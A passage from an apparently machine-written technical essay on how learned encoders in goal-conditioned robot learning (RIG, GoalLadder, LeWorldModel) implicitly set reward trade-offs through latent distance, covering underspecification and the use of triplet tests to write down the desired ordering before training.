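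The table doesn't include every setting. For example, randomly switching off 10% of the predictor's units during training, a common precaution against overfitting, raised success on Push-T from 78% to 96%. The encoder and predictor train together, so this setting may have changed the distances as well as the predictions, but the experiment can't separate the two effects.

### When the reward moves during training

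In LeWorldModel the distances stay the same once training ends, but RIG's encoder, a VAE, keeps training while the agent learns. As the agent improves, it reaches states unlike any in the VAE's first training images. Nair and colleagues warn that the VAE may assign arbitrary latents to these states, so they retrain it at regular intervals on old and new images together. After each retraining, the same recorded step can earn a different reward.

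Nair and colleagues also tried skipping pretraining and instead training the VAE every 3,000 steps on everything the agent had seen. The agent still learned good policies and did far better than with an untrained VAE. So an agent can learn even though each round of VAE training changes the reward, and therefore what the agent is learning to do.

The linear VAE gives an idea of how. If $\lambda$ is now the variance of the training images along the direction in which the puck's movement changes them, then moving the puck far enough to change the image by one unit moves the latent by

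$$\frac{\sqrt{\lambda-\beta\sigma^2}}{\lambda},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the decoder's pixel noise. Take $\sigma^2=1$ and RIG's $\beta$ of 5. While the agent moves at random and rarely touches the puck, $\lambda$ might be 5, and the puck then has no effect on distance. Once the agent has learned to push it a little, $\lambda$ might rise to 10, and the latent moves by 0.22. When the agent pushes the puck all over the table and $\lambda$ reaches 40, the latent moves by only 0.15. The weight of the puck rises and then falls, although the goal image and every setting stay the same. RIG's network isn't linear, so its weights may follow a different course, but they too depend on where the agent has been.

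An encoder that changes during training also makes progress harder to measure. On the real robot, Nair and colleagues had no record of the puck's position during training, so their learning curve for pushing shows the latent-distance reward. If the VAE changed during that run, part of any rise in the curve could come from changes in the VAE rather than improvement in the agent. Their hand measurements of the puck's final position don't have this problem.

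GoalLadder's VAE trains after every step, but Zakharov and Whiteson compute rewards with a frozen copy, which they replace whenever the system updates its goal image. To keep these changes from disrupting learning, they rescale rewards to the range 0 to 1 and raise them to the 20th power. A reward of 0.95 becomes 0.36, one of 0.90 becomes 0.12, and one of 0.50 becomes about one millionth.

Rescaling removes any change in the overall size of distances, but it can't restore their order. If a new copy of the encoder swaps the states that scored 0.95 and 0.90, the state whose reward was three times the other's now has a third of the other's reward. No person chooses the swap, and in GoalLadder no person picks the goal image either. GoalLadder still succeeded in about 95% of attempts on average across seven tasks, so the changes did little harm there. Zakharov and Whiteson acknowledge that visual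 similarity may be a poor guide to progress in some settings.

### Did the designer choose the goal?

One can argue that the designer chose the goal by choosing every setting or accepting its default. Nothing in the environment requires a regularization weight of 0.1 or training that stops after 10 epochs. The linear models of Steck and colleagues support this view. One of their regularizers makes the similarities unique, and a designer who uses it can calculate them from the data with a formula, so not knowing them would be the designer's own fault.

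The opposing argument is that designers can't choose a goal they couldn't have stated. Before training, the designers of a deep encoder couldn't have said how many centimetres of puck error would equal a degree of gripper rotation. They picked the regularizer to prevent collapse or improve predictions, and its influence on distance was a side effect. Steck and colleagues write of "implicit and unintended effects" on similarity when deep models combine several kinds of regularization. In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023) make the related point that robots' learned representations often fail to capture what people care about. They argue that designers have to work on this explicitly, in addition to teaching the task.

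The random seed is the hardest case for the first view. Suppose two engineers make the same decisions about everything except the seed, and their encoders rank a misplaced puck and a misplaced arm in opposite orders. If each engineer chose a goal, they chose different goals for the same reasons. Even if picking the seed counts as a decision, neither engineer had any reason to prefer one seed to another.

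The first view is right that someone who puts a robot to work with a distance that ignores the puck is responsible for the result, because they could have checked. But a designer can be responsible for a ranking without having decided on it. They come closer to deciding when they look at how the encoder ranks particular outcomes and keep it because they agree. A high success rate is only weak evidence that they agree, since reachable test goals rarely require a trade-off between misplacing the puck and misplacing the arm.

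### Underspecification

Machine learning researchers call the engineers' situation underspecification. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. They compare it to a system of equations with more unknowns than independent equations. A procedure that selects models only by held-out performance returns an arbitrary one of these, even if another would behave better in use.

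D'Amour and colleagues found that models differing in as little as the random seed could do equally well on ordinary tests but behave differently on tests designed to probe a particular behaviour. This happened in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. They call the problem underspecification and distinguish it from the more familiar failure in which the training data reward the wrong behaviour. In that case, two models trained in the same way should share the same defects.

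Latent distance is a more extreme case than those D'Amour and colleagues studied. In their work, the loss scores the output that people use, so models give reasonably similar outputs on familiar data and differ mainly on new data. A world model's prediction loss doesn't score the distance to the goal, so two encoders can give different distances even on the training images. Sommer and Schilling's later theorem about two exact world models is the limiting case.

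D'Amour and colleagues propose writing down the required behaviour as an explicit "contract", so that a test can show when a model breaks it. One kind of test modifies an input in controlled ways and checks whether the model's outputs for the different versions come in the right order. They add that training for the required behaviour need not worsen ordinary performance.

### Writing down the order before training

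For latent distance, such a contract could be a list of triplets, each made up of a goal image and two other images, with a note of which should be closer to the goal. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023) defines a similarity triplet by the question of whether one item is closer to a second than to a third. A designer could use triplets as follows:

1. Before training, collect images that differ from a goal image in known ways, such as a puck 2 cm off target or an arm 10 cm out of position. Include near misses and cases where one error has to be weighed against another.
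2. For each pair, write down which image should be closer, and leave the answer blank if it doesn't matter.
3. Train several encoders that differ only in their seed, and compute the distances with the norm that the planner will use.
4. Count how many triplets each encoder gets wrong, and on how many the encoders disagree.

If all the encoders get the same triplet wrong, the designer should change the data or the objective. If they disagree, training hasn't determined that ranking, and the designer has to add something that does.

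Even two triplets can narrow a trade-off considerably. Suppose the squared distance is $a x^2+b y^2$, where $x$ is the block error and $y$ is the arm error. If the designer prefers an arm error of 3 to a block error of 2, then $9b<4a$. If the designer also prefers a block error of 1 to an arm error of 4, then $a<16b$. Together, these give $1.5<\sqrt{a/b}<4$, so a block error must count between 1.5 and 4 times as much as an arm error of the same size.

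In general, if $u$ and $v$ are the displacements from the goal to the two images, a triplet requires $u^\top Mu<v^\top Mv$. This inequality is linear in the entries of $M$, so a designer whose encoder fails can look for a matrix that satisfies all the triplets without retraining the encoder. But with 18,528 free entries and a few hundred triplets, many matrices will satisfy every triplet and still rank other images badly, so the designer has to hold some triplets back for testing.

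If an encoder passes the test on 300 randomly drawn triplets, we can be about 95% confident that it gets fewer than 1% of such triplets wrong. But a planner that picks the lowest-cost candidate out of 9,000 tends to find the rare states that the encoder places too close to the goal. The list should therefore also include states where earlier planners got stuck.

Published work already contains parts of this test. *What Matters to You?* (2023) defines how well a robot's encoder matches a person by comparing the triplets each would produce, using sequences of images instead of single ones. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024) uses a similar definition and leaves the choice of distance open. Other work uses people's answers to improve an encoder, as *SIRL* (2023) does for robot movements and *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) does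 for images of objects.

In Two-Room, You and colleagues compared latent distance with path length using a rank correlation. This is close to a triplet test for a planner, since both depend only on order. The length of the shortest path is an obvious standard for Two-Room. For each of their other three tasks, they had to define a separate physical distance, and a designer who cares about different parts of the scene could reasonably define it differently.

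A fixed list of triplets would be especially useful in systems like RIG and GoalLadder. The designer could rerun it each time the encoder changes, before the new distances rescore the agent's experience. If the new encoder reverses a ranking that matters, the designer could keep the old one. Recording the blank answers would also help, because a change in one would show the designer a trade-off they may find they have an opinion on.
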